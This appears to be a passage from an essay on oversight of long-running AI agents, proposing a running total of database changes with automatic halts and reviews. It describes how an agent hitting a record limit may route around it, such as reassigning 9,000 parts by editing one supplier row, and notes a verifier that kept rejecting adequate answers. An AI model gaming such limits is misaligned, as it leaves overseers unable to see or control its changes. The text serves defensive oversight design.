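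The running total is easy to keep because it needs only a log and some addition. Companies could keep it for every long task and reserve independent audits for work that would be hard to undo. A full review takes a person's time, but in the parts migration it replaces forty approvals with one serious decision.

A more troubling objection is that the first plan may be wrong, as the charity's plan for wells was. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, studied agents that built video games over roughly a thousand model calls. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its first plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run, but all the sampled work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was scope approved after the agent wrote the plan. Bai and colleagues conclude that it is better to judge a long run by its current goal than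 by its first plan.

That is probably right for a game, but their measure counted any change approved along the way as part of the goal, so it could not have detected drift through approvals. The original migration would have scored close to 100 percent by that measure. The procedure lets people replace a bad plan, as long as someone reviews the whole project first and keeps the old plan visible. Planners can also reduce halts by listing likely changes in advance, as manufacturers of AI medical devices do.

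Too much checking can also do harm. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, which can turn a success into a failure. Adding an untrained supervisor to their five-agent system lowered performance, while adding a trained one raised it by 5.34 points. A company should therefore test its auditor on finished work of known quality before giving it the power to stop anything.

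### Gaming the total and tiring of it

Any single measure of change will miss some changes. In the parts database, for example, a small table might link supplier codes to suppliers. The agent could assign 9,000 parts to a different supplier by editing one row, which would count as one altered record. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that keeps running into a limit on altered records will tend to find solutions that alter few records. Separate limits on other kinds of change would help. It would also help if a reviewer chose some checks only after the work has halted, when the agent can no longer work around them.

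People can also start a new project to get a new allowance. If the company split the parts migration into four projects of ten steps, each could alter 2 percent of the records without a halt. Attaching the limit to the database prevents this because changes from every project are counted together, much as European environmental law counts neighboring peat bogs together.

Reviewers may soon stop noticing a total that appears beside every request and is nearly always fine, just as they tire of permission prompts. This is the main reason to make the halt automatic, since it works even if nobody has looked at the total for weeks.

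Better displays may help during the review. Zhao and colleagues had eight people use either their interface or an existing one to answer questions about what an agent had done. With the new interface, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93 percent right instead of 80. The study was very small, and the interface's developers ran it, but it suggests that some oversight fails because the information is hard to find.

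No display can stop a reviewer from granting every extension, but the company can record how often reviewers simply raise the limit. If they nearly always do, the full review has probably become one more prompt to approve out of habit. The company can also occasionally insert a practice case with a serious fault in the accumulated changes and see whether the reviewer finds it.
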